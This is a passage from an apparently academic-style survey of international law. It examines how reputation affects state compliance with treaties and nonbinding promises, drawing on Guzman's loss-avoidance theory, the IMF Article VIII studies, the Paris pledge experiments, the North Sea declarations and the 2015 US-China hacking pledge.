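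*Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* offers two replies. First, in several of the countries that Western governments find most threatening, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, the real decision-makers had barely changed over a long period. Second, foreign politics is hard to read from outside, so observers may rely on the state's record even when they know that a new government has taken over. The article also cites Guzman's more cautious view that a new regime's ability to escape the old one's stigma depends on the circumstances. These replies work well against the idea that every election clears a state's record. They don't solve the problem of leaders' short horizons, because a departing leader can ignore a reputational loss even if the state will bear it for decades.

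Leaders may also have reputations of their own, which would give them a personal reason to be careful about breaking promises. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that a leader's choices at home can shape what foreigners expect of that leader. But they study expectations about how leaders will behave in international crises, not whether they will keep promises.

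### Unreliable, or just of a different mind?

A government may break a promise because it doesn't take promises seriously, or because it no longer wants what the agreement was meant to achieve. Brewster points out that treaties are policies as well as legal obligations, so a breach may show only that the policy has changed. Partners should then expect breaches of other agreements that conflict with the new policy, but they have no reason to expect breaches elsewhere. The reputational loss in the compliance condition is therefore smaller, sometimes much smaller.

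Accused governments try to encourage the more favourable interpretation. Morse and Pratt (2019) describe a two-stage defence, in which a state first denies the violation or calls it an accident, then plays down its seriousness or promises to follow the rules in future.

Brewster thinks this leaves Guzman's theory too flexible to test. In 2002 the Bush administration raised steel tariffs in violation of World Trade Organization rules. This could be read as contempt for international agreements in general, which would hurt its reputation for many years, or as showing only that the United States protects politically sensitive industries, which everybody knew. Because the theory permits both readings, it can explain compliance by saying the reputational loss would have been large, and a breach by saying the loss was small. Brewster (2009), in *Unpacking the State's Reputation*, calls reputation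 used in this way an "error term".

Guzman can answer that he claims only that reputation has some effect at the margin, and Brewster accepts that her criticism would not apply to so modest a claim. But she thinks he promised a theory of when states comply. Downs and Jones come closer to providing one. Their view can be tested, because it implies that the steel tariffs should have made other governments warier of American promises about steel, textiles and farm goods, but should not have changed what NATO members expected.

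### When states would have complied anyway

In *The Limits of International Law* (2005), the best-known sceptical book on the subject, Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner argue that much of what looks like obedience to international law is either coincidence of interest, where a state wanted to do what the rule requires anyway, or coercion, where a stronger state forces it to. They accept that states also coordinate on shared rules and cooperate in pairs, but they doubt that treaties can solve collective action problems among many states. They also think that unwritten customary law has no independent influence on what states do.

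Goldsmith and Posner accept that states and their leaders care about reputation. "They clearly do care", they write in a passage that Guzman quotes. But they question how much behaviour reputation explains once other motives are accounted for. When interests coincide, a state has nothing to gain from a violation, so the compliance condition holds even if reputation is worth nothing. When a powerful state makes a credible threat, the expected loss from retaliation is enough by itself to secure compliance. In both cases, breaking its word might well damage the state's reputation, but the state complies for other reasons.

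In Guzman's model, other governments expect a state with a good reputation to keep a promise if the sacrifice is no more than some amount, say 10. For a state with a bad reputation, the limit is 4. Both kinds of state keep a promise that requires a sacrifice of 2 and break one that requires 15, so nobody learns anything from either. A state's choice reveals which kind it is only when the sacrifice is between 4 and 10. Goldsmith and Posner in effect believe that few international promises fall in that range, at least among those with many parties, while Guzman believes that a good number do.

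He answered their more specific doubts. They observed that some treaties are obsolete and that states can break them harmlessly. He agreed, because nobody expects compliance with such treaties, but said this has no bearing on other treaties. They also doubted that reputation could easily explain why states comply with some treaties more than with others. He replied that the temptation to break a treaty varies, since ignoring an agreed border may start a war, while ignoring a human rights treaty may benefit a country's rulers.

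These answers are fair. Goldsmith and Posner use reputation to explain agreements between two states but, Guzman complains, ignore it for agreements among many. It isn't obvious why a government would learn from a breach in one setting and not in the other. But Brewster's point about Kyoto helps Goldsmith and Posner, because other governments may learn that a country is unreliable and still have no sensible way to exclude it. Thompson, who is friendlier to Guzman, thinks Guzman's final conclusions on reputation are close to those of Goldsmith and Posner and of Downs and Jones.

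### Promises whose breach harms no partner

Geisinger and Stein claim that governments join human rights treaties to win esteem, and their main evidence is the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2006. At the time, only about forty of the UN's 192 members had their own disability laws. Around 80% of disabled people lived in developing countries, and the convention did not oblige rich states to cover poor states' compliance costs. No one made loans or aid conditional on joining. Yet China, Costa Rica and Mexico took leading parts in the negotiations, and states agreed on the text faster than on any earlier human rights treaty. Geisinger and Stein conclude that governments wanted to conform with the rest of the world.

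The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences, raises the same puzzle. The law professor Roger Alford argued in *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court*, published by Opinio Juris, that reciprocity, retaliation and reputation do not explain why states join. Most member states send no troops abroad and will never be tempted to break the court's rules, so they give up nothing by joining. He thought they gained reputation anyway, because they looked good beside countries that refused to join, above all the United States.

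Guzman replied in *Reputation, Human Rights, and Humanitarian Law, A Response to Roger Alford* (Opinio Juris, 2008) that joining can't improve Switzerland's reputation for compliance if everyone already expects it to respect the court's rules. He guessed that Switzerland had joined because joining demanded little of it and showed vague support for the court, or perhaps pleased an ally. That explanation would also fit the disability convention fairly well, at least for governments that didn't expect much trouble from it.

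Guzman conceded Alford's other point, though, that a state that refuses to join may look unwilling to cooperate. He thought this had happened to the United States over both the court and Kyoto. Strictly speaking, it had lost a reputation for cooperation, not for compliance, since it had broken no promise. Guzman added that once a treaty is on offer, a state can no longer just stay silent, because it will be seen as refusing unless it joins.

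A state may sign a promise it fully expects to break, because approval comes before any damage from the breach. Suppose signing brings approval worth 3, and breaking the promise in five years will do damage of 6. At an annual discount factor of 0.8, that damage counts for only about 2 today, so the state signs.

If standing within a group also matters, the compliance condition needs another term on the side of the losses. This would help explain why states keep some promises that no partner relies on. But standing doesn't always favour compliance. Brewster (2009) notes that a government might want to use force to stop a genocide without the UN Security Council's permission. Doing so would break the law, but it might raise the government's standing with other states. An independent commission described NATO's bombing of Serbia as illegal but legitimate.

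Brewster's 2021 essay distinguishes a state's reputation from the self-esteem of the people in its government. Praise for doing what everyone expected adds nothing to a state's reputation, but it may please officials and encourage them to continue. Some leaders, however, take pride in defying international norms and can use foreign condemnation to gain popularity at home, so the esteem of other governments restrains them weakly or not at all.

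### A reputation for toughness

Governments also want others to believe that they will fight, stand by their allies and refuse bad bargains. Breaking a promise may strengthen that belief. A leader who breaks an agreement to confront a rival loses some credibility as a partner but gains some as an opponent, and the compliance condition has to include both effects. If the lost trust is worth 5 and the added deterrence is worth 7, reputation as a whole is a reason to break the promise.

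Guzman treats looking tough like any other benefit of a violation, one that may outweigh the loss of trust but doesn't remove it. But a government that breaks an arms agreement to look strong may end up less secure if other states come to see it as a threat. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* argues that other states have responded to such breaches by forming hostile alliances, arming themselves and refusing informal help. This argument is more plausible for promises about weapons and territory than for trade disputes, where looking tough doesn't make other states fear for their security.

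Most of the objections reduce the reputational loss without eliminating it. If a state has separate reputations for different kinds of agreements, a breach affects only similar agreements that are worth no more to the state than the one it broke. A leader with a short term in office counts less of the loss. There is no loss when everyone expected the breach, when the state's reputation is too settled for one more breach to change it, or when other governments would only hurt themselves by acting on what they learned. Leaders also ignore the loss if they will be gone before it arrives and don't care what follows. Where coincidence of interest or coercion already produces compliance, the loss remains but isn't needed to secure it. A reward for toughness can also outweigh the loss.

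## What does the evidence show about reputation and nonbinding promises?

Lenders put a price on one part of a government's reputation, even though nobody can observe that reputation directly. Suppose a lender needs an expected return of 3% and thinks there is a 2% chance that a government will default and repay only half of what it owes. The lender has to charge about 4% interest. If the chance of default rises to 10%, it has to charge about 8.4%, and a government that borrows a billion dollars pays about $44 million more a year.

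The political scientist Michael Tomz tested whether lenders behave this way by studying three centuries of international lending to governments (Tomz 2007). In his theory, investors are wary of first-time borrowers and offer better terms as a government builds a record of repayment. A government's standing changes when it does something investors didn't expect. If they already think a government pays only in good times, they learn little from a default in a depression, but full repayment in a depression improves their opinion.

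Tomz found strong support for this theory and surprisingly little sign that creditors forced governments to repay by threatening war, imposing trade sanctions or agreeing among themselves to refuse defaulters new loans. This finding fits Guzman's account of reputation well, because each investor was only protecting its own money.

Debt is an easy case for the theory, though, because missed payments are obvious and a lender can charge one government more without hurting anyone else. Loans are also binding contracts with private investors, so they reveal little about what a government loses by breaking a nonbinding promise to another government. And a high interest rate after a default may partly reflect the poverty that caused the default.

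### A monetary promise that governments could choose to make

Article VIII of the treaty that set up the International Monetary Fund (IMF) lets researchers compare governments that made a promise with governments that didn't. It forbids restrictions on payments for ordinary international transactions, so an importer who owes money to a foreign supplier must be able to get the currency to pay. Members choose whether and when to accept this obligation, and cannot later withdraw their acceptance. Until they accept, a transitional rule lets them keep the restrictions they had when they joined. The IMF offers no direct reward for accepting and rarely punishes a breach.

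Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, followed 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. Accepting Article VIII certainly didn't guarantee compliance. The Dominican Republic was bound for all 31 years and restricted payments in every one of them, while 38 countries had perfect records. (Some of the restrictions may have been lawful, because the IMF's board can approve them temporarily, and Simmons did not separate those out.)

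She then compared governments in similar economic circumstances. A government that had not accepted Article VIII had an 87% chance of restricting payments, compared with 69% for one that had. The difference was largest, at about 27 percentage points, two years after a country had last used restrictions. After five years it was about 2 points, because by then hardly any government brought restrictions back, whether or not it had accepted Article VIII.

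Simmons thinks that governments complied with the rule to protect their reputation with traders and investors. IMF pressure doesn't explain the pattern, because governments that were borrowing from the IMF broke the rule more often than others. Governments were much more likely to comply when their neighbours did, which makes sense if investors compare countries within a region. Countries known for respecting the law at home also complied more, but democracy by itself made no difference. Countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, were less likely to break the rule when high world interest rates made foreign capital harder to attract.

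All of this fits a reputational explanation, but it is indirect. Simmons measured what governments did, not what violators lost.

### Did the promise change governments, or did willing governments promise?

Jana von Stein, another political scientist, used the same data to argue that Simmons had overestimated the promise's effect, because governments already inclined to comply were more likely to sign. In a hypothetical case, 50 governments like open markets and restrict payments in 20% of years, while 50 others don't and restrict payments in 80% of years. Forty of the first group and ten of the second sign a treaty that doesn't change any government's behaviour. The signatories restrict payments in 32% of years and the others in 68%, so the treaty appears to have cut restrictions by more than half.

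Researchers can correct for this effect, called screening, by comparing similar governments, as Simmons did for economic conditions. But this works only if they can measure whatever made some governments keener to sign, and there is no good measure of, for example, a finance minister's commitment to open markets.

The way countries joined gave von Stein good reason to suspect screening. The IMF usually urged a government to accept Article VIII only after it had removed most or all of its restrictions. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) shows that the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they signed. In those years they already behaved like countries that had signed. They restricted payments least in the year of signing and somewhat more afterwards, which is odd if they were trying to build a lasting reputation.

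To estimate the effect of factors she couldn't measure, von Stein first used measurable facts about each country to predict whether it would sign. Some countries signed despite a low predicted chance of doing so. If the same countries also restricted payments less than their circumstances would suggest, an unmeasured factor probably influenced both. She found a clear link of this kind among signatories, and a weaker one among nonsignatories that could have been chance.

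After this correction, the promise reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and by almost nothing after that. Von Stein concluded that selection accounted for between 31% and 95% of the effect found by the standard method, depending on the year. In her view, Article VIII works mainly by screening out governments that don't intend to comply, because joining takes enough effort to deter them. Investors can therefore learn something from a signature even if it doesn't restrain anyone.

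Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They agree that treaties screen for governments that are likely to comply, and say treaties would be worthless as commitments if they didn't. But they argue that a government that signs in good faith may later face a crisis it didn't foresee, and its promise may restrain it then. They also argue that if a government removes restrictions in order to sign, the treaty is partly responsible for that improvement.

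Simmons and Hopkins also raise statistical objections. Von Stein's model included a marker for the years after a country had signed. Only signatories have such years, so the marker predicts signing perfectly, which makes estimates from this type of model unreliable. Simmons and Hopkins also reran the model without its correction for selection. If selection explained most of the disagreement, the estimate should have risen most of the way back to 27 points, but it rose only from about 13 to 16. Most of the gap came from other modelling choices, mainly how each model accounted for the time since a country last had restrictions.

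They then tried a different method, matching. For 66 countries that signed, they looked for others that had restricted payments equally often in the previous four years and were similar in wealth, trade, democracy and other respects. They found good matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches.

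| | Method | Estimated fall in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| **Simmons** | Compares governments in similar economic conditions | 18 points on average, 27 at the peak |
| **von Stein** | Also corrects for unmeasured reasons to sign | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
| **Simmons and Hopkins** | Matches each signatory with a similar country | 24 points in the year after signing (plausible range 4 to 43) |

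Matching doesn't fully answer von Stein's objection, because it can only match countries on characteristics that researchers have measured. Two countries may look identical for four years until one gets a new finance minister who decides to abolish controls. The IMF then invites that country to sign, but not the other. Matching would wrongly attribute the effect of the minister's decision to the treaty. Simmons and Hopkins tried to reduce this risk by also matching countries on their openness to foreign capital and their membership of the world trade system, which are reasonable but imperfect signs of commitment to open markets.

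The promise probably helped some governments stay open in the first year or two, when they were most likely to relapse. How much it helped is uncertain, and nobody has estimated a large effect for later years.

### Do voters care about a pledge with no penalty?

Experimenters can avoid the selection problem by randomly choosing who is told that a promise exists. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change suits this approach. It is a binding treaty, but the targets that countries choose for cutting their emissions are promises they aren't legally bound to keep.

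Tingley and Tomz (2020), in *International commitments and domestic opinion*, surveyed 2,230 American adults in late 2018, after the United States had announced it would leave the Paris Agreement. Some read about a future in which the country joined and pledged to cut emissions by 25%, and others read that it stayed out and made no pledge. All of them then chose between three policies. A 25% cut would add $32 a month to a typical household's energy bill, a 10% cut would add $10, and doing nothing would add nothing. In a further experiment with 1,248 people, the government's pledge in the scenario was a cut of either 10% or 30%.

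| What the government had pledged | Prefer a 25% cut to no action | Prefer a 25% cut to a 10% cut | Prefer a 10% cut to no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 64% | 36% | 74% |
| **A 10% cut** | 76% | 28% | 84% |
| **A 25% cut** | 78% | 65% | 75% |
| **A 30% cut** | 69% | 57% | 71% |

The pledge mattered most when one policy would keep it and the other would break it. A 25% pledge raised support for the larger cut from a minority to a clear majority, but it didn't affect the choice between a 10% cut and no action, since both would break it. A modest pledge made people less willing to exceed it. The 25% pledge also increased support for a 25% cut over no action among Democrats, independents and Republicans, with the largest increase, 19 points, among Republicans.

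Some of this may come from the survey's wording, which told people in the pledge group which policies would "honor" the pledge and which would "violate" it. Outside a survey, an opponent or a journalist would have to point that out. Tingley and Tomz also didn't try to find out whether people thought breaking a promise was wrong or feared that other countries would trust the United States less. Only the fear of losing trust is reputational in Guzman's sense.

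Criticism from abroad can make breaking a pledge more unpopular, as Tingley and Tomz found in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (2022). In their first experiment, 2,884 Americans read that their government had pledged a 25% cut and then made a 25% cut, a 5% cut or no cut. Half also read that many countries said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

Without criticism, 73% approved of the full cut and 64% approved of the 5% cut, so a government could break most of its promise and lose only 9 points. With criticism, approval of the 5% cut fell to 42%. Criticism made almost no difference when the government had kept its promise, or when it had done nothing, because only 17% approved of that anyway. An apology and a promise to do better were enough to shrink the drop in approval for the 5% cut from 22 points to 8. A defiant reply helped little.

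Those results don't show how much of the anger at inaction comes from the broken promise, since many Americans simply want lower emissions. Casler, Clark and Zucker (2024), in *Do Pledges Bind?*, tried to separate the two. In one experiment, all the participants read about a president with generally pro-climate policies, and some also read that these policies would probably meet the country's target. Those who read this approved of the president more. But they may have taken the extra sentence to mean that the policies were stronger, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the promise.

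In another of their experiments, Americans of all parties disapproved when a president's policies fell short of the pledge, especially when other countries were meeting theirs. They also thought the failure would damage the country's international reputation. Yet when people chose between candidates who also differed in many other ways, a candidate's position on the pledge had little effect on Republicans' votes.

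Real elections also give reason for caution. Casler and colleagues cite a survey in which 55% of Americans thought Donald Trump's 2017 decision to leave the Paris Agreement had hurt American leadership. Trump won the presidency again in 2024 and ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office. The agreement allows withdrawal, so neither decision was a breach. Voters may dislike a government's change of course on an international promise and still vote for that government because of other issues.

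### The North Sea declarations

Ministers from North Sea countries began meeting in the 1980s because the existing pollution treaties were producing agreements slowly. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Ministerial Declarations* (1995) collects the nonbinding declarations they adopted at Bremen in 1984, London in 1987 and The Hague in 1990. At London the ministers promised to cut the nutrients and toxic substances reaching vulnerable parts of the sea by about half between 1985 and 1995, and to phase out the burning of waste at sea. At The Hague they listed the chemicals covered and set a target of a 70% cut for the most dangerous, including mercury and lead.

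David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff, who edited a 1998 book on how countries carry out environmental commitments, cite the declarations as nonbinding promises that changed policy. Burning waste at sea ended in 1991, ahead of schedule. Britain had long defended dumping at sea, but it agreed to stop dumping sewage sludge and did so in 1998. Britain's reversal is the most persuasive part of the case because screening can't easily explain why a reluctant participant changed course.

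Countries did less well on their promises to cut farm pollution. Phosphorus fell a good deal, largely because sewage works can remove it, but most countries missed the target for nitrogen, much of which washes off fields. The environment ministers who made these promises depended heavily on farmers to keep them, but had little control over farmers. According to the North Sea Conference's *Ministerial Declaration Of The Fourth International Conference*, ministers met in Copenhagen in December 1993 partly to discuss problems in meeting the commitments on nutrients and pesticides. This time, agriculture ministers also attended.

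It is hard to tell how much of the success was due to the declarations. In 1988 a toxic algal bloom spread along the Scandinavian coast and a virus killed thousands of seals, so voters were demanding action anyway. Much of the policy also became binding through European Community laws on sewage and farm nitrates in 1991 and a new treaty on the north-east Atlantic in 1992. After that, governments that cut pollution were obeying the law as well as keeping a political promise.

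The declarations may have mattered most by making those laws easier to agree on. *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms* (Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad, 2006) compares the North Sea with efforts to control air pollution and fishing subsidies, and finds that governments agree on ambitious rules more easily in soft-law institutions. Once every government had publicly accepted a 50% cut, arguing for a much smaller one when negotiating the binding version would have been awkward.

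### The American and Chinese promise on commercial hacking

The North Sea states were friendly neighbours that shared a problem, whereas the United States and China were rivals when they made a nonbinding promise about hacking in September 2015. Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the hacking of companies to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own firms. The promise did not prohibit ordinary spying on governments, and it had no inspection system. China was accused of hacking companies regularly for this purpose but denied that it had ever done so.

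Chinese hacking of companies did fall sharply. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that break-ins it attributed to groups based in China had dropped by about 90% in two years. But the decline had started in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, so the promise can't explain all of the drop.

The threat of retaliation is one rival explanation. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies. In April 2015 Obama gave himself the power to impose sanctions on foreign hackers, and in late August, weeks before Xi's visit, American officials told reporters they were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies. Xi then sent a senior security official to Washington to negotiate. China's leaders may have stopped the hacking because they feared sanctions, and used the promise as a dignified way to give in.

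Changes inside China may also have contributed. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, and both gave him reasons to stop military hackers from working for companies on the side. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, so some of the apparent fall may have come from hackers becoming more careful. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported attempted break-ins at American technology and drug companies within weeks of the announcement.

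The improvement didn't last. In November 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said that China was well outside the bounds of the agreement. The next month prosecutors charged two men whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security with a long campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems. By then the United States had already imposed tariffs on a large share of Chinese goods, so the threat of economic punishment was a weaker deterrent and China had less to gain from restraint.

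Even so, the promise changed how other governments could respond. China had made Britain a similar promise in October 2015, and the G20 group of large economies had adopted the same rule that November. When Britain joined the United States in accusing China in 2018, it could say that China had broken its word to Britain as well. China may have lost some credibility, but no one has measured how much, and its relations with both countries were already getting worse for other reasons.

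### Does it matter whether the promise is legally binding?

The debt and IMF research can't test Guzman's assumption that breaking a treaty does more damage to a state's reputation than breaking soft law, because it covers only binding promises. The North Sea states made their promises first in soft law and then in binding law, but public concern and scientific knowledge were changing at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the legal form mattered.

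Experiments on public opinion offer more direct evidence. In a 2020 study, Tingley and Tomz told a random selection of participants, but not the others, that the Paris Agreement was voluntary. This had no effect on support for keeping the pledge. But no participants were told that the pledge was binding, and many may have assumed it was voluntary anyway. On torture, calling a rule binding has little effect on public attitudes, while making it precise and letting outsiders enforce it matters more. *Preferences and Compliance with International Law* (2021) also argues that nonbinding norms, including UN recommendations, can lead voters to expect more of their governments.

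If the same were true of foreign governments, breaking a clearly worded nonbinding promise could damage a state's reputation about as much as breaking a treaty. But officials who negotiate agreements probably pay more attention to legal form than the public does. A better test would be to ask these officials how far they would trust a state that had broken a promise, varying only whether the promise was binding.

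SALT II came close to being such a test by accident, because the legal duty behind it lapsed in 1981. Neither American compliance with the limits nor Soviet encryption of missile signals changed noticeably after it lapsed. This is only one case, and the duty was much weaker than that of a ratified treaty.

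## Why would states choose a promise that is cheaper to break?

A government that chooses soft law over a treaty lowers the penalty for breaking both its own promise and its partner's. That seems self-defeating if the purpose of an agreement is to be able to rely on the other side. Guzman argues that the penalties for breaking an international promise destroy value instead of transferring it to the other party, as penalties for breaking a contract do. On this theory, called loss avoidance, states choose soft law when a treaty's larger penalties would do them more harm than the extra violations it would deter.

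Guzman first applied this reasoning to clauses that send disputes to a tribunal in *The Cost of Credibility* (2002). He extended it to the choice between treaties and soft law in a 2003 paper on the design of agreements, published in final form in 2005. Guzman and Meyer later made it one of their four explanations for soft law.

### Who gets what the violator loses?

Suppose a supplier breaks a contract, the buyer loses 100, and a court orders the supplier to pay the buyer 100, which covers the loss. The payment only moves money from one to the other, so apart from lawyers' fees it costs them nothing jointly. When they sign the contract, they therefore care about the level of damages only because it affects how they will behave.

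Damages can even allow a breach that leaves nobody worse off. If another customer offers the supplier an extra 150 for the same goods, the supplier can break the contract, pay the first buyer 100 and keep 50. Economists call this an efficient breach.

Guzman contrasts this with an imagined arms agreement in which the United States and Russia promise to reduce their nuclear stockpiles. If Russia breaks the agreement, its reputation suffers around the world. The United States learns how reliable Russia is, but Guzman thinks this is worth only a small fraction of the harm to Russia. The rest of that harm is a net sanction, meaning a loss to the violator that no other party to the agreement gains.

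Retaliation is wasteful too, since it hurts both sides. Reciprocity is closer to damages, because the injured state no longer bears the burden of complying and the violator loses the benefit of that compliance. Guzman suggests this may be why states normally let each other withdraw cooperation after a breach, although they could write agreements that forbid it.

When a state breaks an agreement and its reputation suffers, other governments learn which deals with it to avoid. In *The Cost of Credibility*, Guzman accepts that this information is probably worth at least as much to all other states together as the violator loses, so the world as a whole may lose nothing. But when an agreement is between two states, most of the benefit goes to outsiders. Members keep more of the benefit if there are many of them or if they deal mainly with each other, so they have less reason to avoid strong penalties.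 Guzman thinks this may explain why the North American Free Trade Agreement included dispute procedures, since Canada and Mexico together accounted for about a third of American trade.

### Three sets of circumstances

When states sign an agreement, they don't know how tempting it will later be to break it. Guzman divides the possible circumstances into three sets. In the first, the parties comply whether they have signed a treaty or soft law. In the second, they comply only if they have signed a treaty. In the third, one of them breaks the agreement in either case.

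As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, and a violator loses 5 for breaking soft law and 30 for breaking a treaty. In 70 of the futures, a state would gain less than 5 by cheating, so it complies under either form. In another 10, it would gain between 5 and 30, so only a treaty would stop it from cheating. In the remaining 20, it would gain more than 30, so neither form would stop it.

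The legal form makes no difference in the first 70 futures. In the next 10 the parties are better off with a treaty, because it prevents a harmful breach. Soft law is better only in the last 20, where the violator breaks the promise under either form and loses an extra 25 under a treaty.

Guzman reaches this conclusion by elimination, and his argument depends on the assumption that states choose whichever form is best for them jointly. He observes that they often choose soft law. Since soft law gives them no benefit in the first set of circumstances and leaves them worse off in the second, it must benefit them enough in the third to make up for the loss.

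Guzman illustrates the trade-off with two countries that have promised to change their environmental policies and must decide whether to let a tribunal hear disputes. Each country gets 5 if both comply and nothing if both break the agreement. If only one complies, it loses 5, and the cheat gets an amount that varies with circumstances. To keep the example simple, he assumes that if one country cheats, so does the other, and that a violator loses 2 in reputation if there is a tribunal to identify the breach and nothing if there isn't.

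| | Chance that both comply | Expected payoff to each country |
|---|---|---|
| **No tribunal** | 50% | 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 |
| **Tribunal with a small effect on compliance** | 60% | 5 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 2.2 |
| **Tribunal with a larger effect on compliance** | 70% | 5 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 2.9 |

The countries do better with the tribunal only if it raises compliance above about 64%. If it raises compliance to only 60%, they do better without it, even though they would break their promises more often.

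### When soft law is the better choice

We can write the same comparison as a general condition, though this version is an illustration and does not come from Guzman's papers. Let pS be the chance of a violation under soft law and pH the chance under a treaty. Let L be the joint harm from a breach, which is the victim's loss minus the violator's gain before any penalty. The net sanction is s under soft law and h under a treaty.

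The expected loss is pS(L + s) under soft law and pH(L + h) under a treaty. Soft law is better when its expected loss is smaller, which rearranges to

(pS − pH)(L + s) < pH(h − s).

The left side is what a treaty saves by deterring some breaches, and the right side is the penalty it adds to those it fails to deter.

In the example of 100 futures, pS is 0.30, pH is 0.20, s is 5 and h is 30. If L is 40, the left side is 0.10 × 45 = 4.5 and the right side is 0.20 × 25 = 5, so soft law is slightly better.

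| | Number of futures | Loss in each under soft law | Loss in each under a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The state complies under either form** | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| **The state complies only under a treaty** | 10 | 45 | 0 |
| **The state breaks its promise under either form** | 20 | 45 | 70 |
| **Average over all 100** | | 13.5 | 14 |

A small change would reverse the result. If the treaty lowered the chance of a breach to 19% instead of 20%, or if a breach did joint harm of 46 instead of 40, the treaty would be better. Governments can't estimate these quantities nearly that precisely, so in a close case they could easily choose the wrong form.

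The condition also depends on h being larger than s. Nobody has established that breaking a treaty damages a state's reputation more than breaking soft law does, as the evidence on public opinion and SALT II showed. If the penalties were the same, both sides of the condition would be zero and the legal form wouldn't matter.

Another assumption is that a breach does more harm than good. When a violator gains more than its partner loses, L is negative, and a treaty that prevents the breach makes the parties jointly worse off. Guzman thinks this matters little in practice, because international penalties are so weak that states break their promises too often.

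One might expect states to want the strongest commitments where most is at stake, but *The Cost of Credibility* predicts that dispute clauses will be rarer in high-stakes agreements. Guzman reasons that when a state has a great deal to gain from a breach, a somewhat larger loss of reputation will seldom change its mind. In the example, suppose a treaty lowers the chance of a breach only from 30% to 29%. The left side of the condition falls to 0.45 and the right side rises to 7.25, so soft law wins easily. (If the joint harm were large enough, though, preventing even one breach in a hundred would justify a treaty.)

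International lawyers usually explain the same pattern by saying that governments won't let a court decide a case if losing would harm them too much. Guzman finds this unconvincing, because a government that lost such a case could ignore the judgment and accept the damage to its reputation.

### Agreements without judges or inspectors

Loss avoidance can also explain why many treaties have no tribunal and little monitoring. Both would help expose breaches, which deters some of them and makes the rest more damaging to the state that commits them. Guzman treats legal form, tribunals and monitoring as partial substitutes. A treaty with strict reporting and no tribunal might restrain a state as much as one with a tribunal and light reporting.

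Guzman surveyed 100 treaties published in the United Nations Treaty Series up to May 1998 and found that only 20 committed the parties in advance to let a neutral third party settle their disputes. Twelve of those 20 were bilateral investment treaties, which require a government that seizes a foreign investor's property to pay compensation.

The investment treaties fit the theory well. Compensation passes from the violator to the injured investor, so a tribunal can deter breaches without destroying as much value. But the tribunal clauses also have a simpler explanation. Governments sign investment treaties to reassure foreign investors, who would find a promise of compensation much less reassuring if no tribunal could order it.

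Koremenos (2007), in *If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions*, found such provisions in about half of a random sample of agreements, a much higher share than Guzman found. The two counts are compatible because Guzman counted only clauses that send a dispute to a third party even if one side no longer wants that when the dispute arises, while Koremenos included weaker ones too. Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, explains that dispute resolution provisions range from encouraging friendly negotiations to requiring a court's decision.

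Her 2007 article also found that dispute provisions are more common when states have a strong incentive to cheat or are uncertain about the future. This appears to conflict with Guzman's prediction that a larger gain from cheating makes a tribunal less attractive. Both could be right if states avoid a tribunal when nobody wants to cheat and also when the temptation is too strong for a tribunal to make a difference. Testing this would require comparing moderate temptations with very strong ones.

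The pattern of formal punishments is also mixed. In *What's Left Out and Why?*, Koremenos (2012) found punishment provisions in 77 of 234 agreements, including 46% of economic agreements and 44% of human rights agreements, but only 17% of security agreements and 9% of environmental ones. The low figure for security fits Guzman's argument about high stakes. The even lower figure for the environment is harder to explain that way, since many environmental agreements deal with less dangerous matters.

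Monitoring fits the theory less well than tribunals do. The stakes in disarmament are very high, yet Koremenos reports that 63% of disarmament agreements give an international organisation a formal role in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. A likely reason is that inspectors, besides exposing violators to blame, can warn a state that its partner is cheating while there is still time to respond, which reduces the harm from the breach.

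A missing punishment clause doesn't always mean that states wanted violations to have light consequences, either. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no formal punishment provisions, although a state could gain a great deal by secretly building nuclear weapons. Koremenos argues that its members understood that they might punish a violator and deliberately left the matter informal. By contrast, the International Coffee Agreements that began in the early 1960s set out punishments in great detail, but this doesn't show that violating them was riskier than violating the nuclear treaty.

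Tribunals also make mistakes, which makes them less useful to states. In Guzman's model, if a tribunal blames the wrong state a quarter of the time, other governments doubt its rulings, so the losing state suffers three-quarters of the full damage to its reputation and the winning state suffers the other quarter. Together the two states lose as much as they would with a perfect tribunal, but each has less reason to comply because an innocent state may be blamed and a guilty one may escape blame. Guzman therefore expects states to accept tribunals more readily when the judges are accurate, and suggests that specialist judges might help.

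States can also reduce expected losses by promising less. Guzman imagines an agreement between the United States and India to help American companies use Indian call centres. The most ambitious terms would be worth 100 to the two countries together, but there is a 50% chance that the United States will break them and suffer a reputational loss of 30, so their expected value is 85. Weaker terms would be worth only 95, but the chance of a breach would fall to 10%. Their expected value is 92, so the countries choose them. For the same reason, the countries might add an escape clause that lets a government suspend its obligations in an emergency.

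In 1998 the International Labour Organization adopted a declaration on basic labour rights without strong enforcement. Some people later proposed enforcing it with trade sanctions. Guzman objects that governments had agreed to the labour standards and the weak enforcement as a package. We can't infer that they would have accepted the same standards if breaching them could lead to sanctions.

### Are states simply cautious?

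A more familiar explanation for soft law is that states are risk averse, meaning they would accept a somewhat worse result on average to avoid the chance of a very bad one. A government that fears being trapped in a burdensome obligation might prefer a promise it can break with little consequence.

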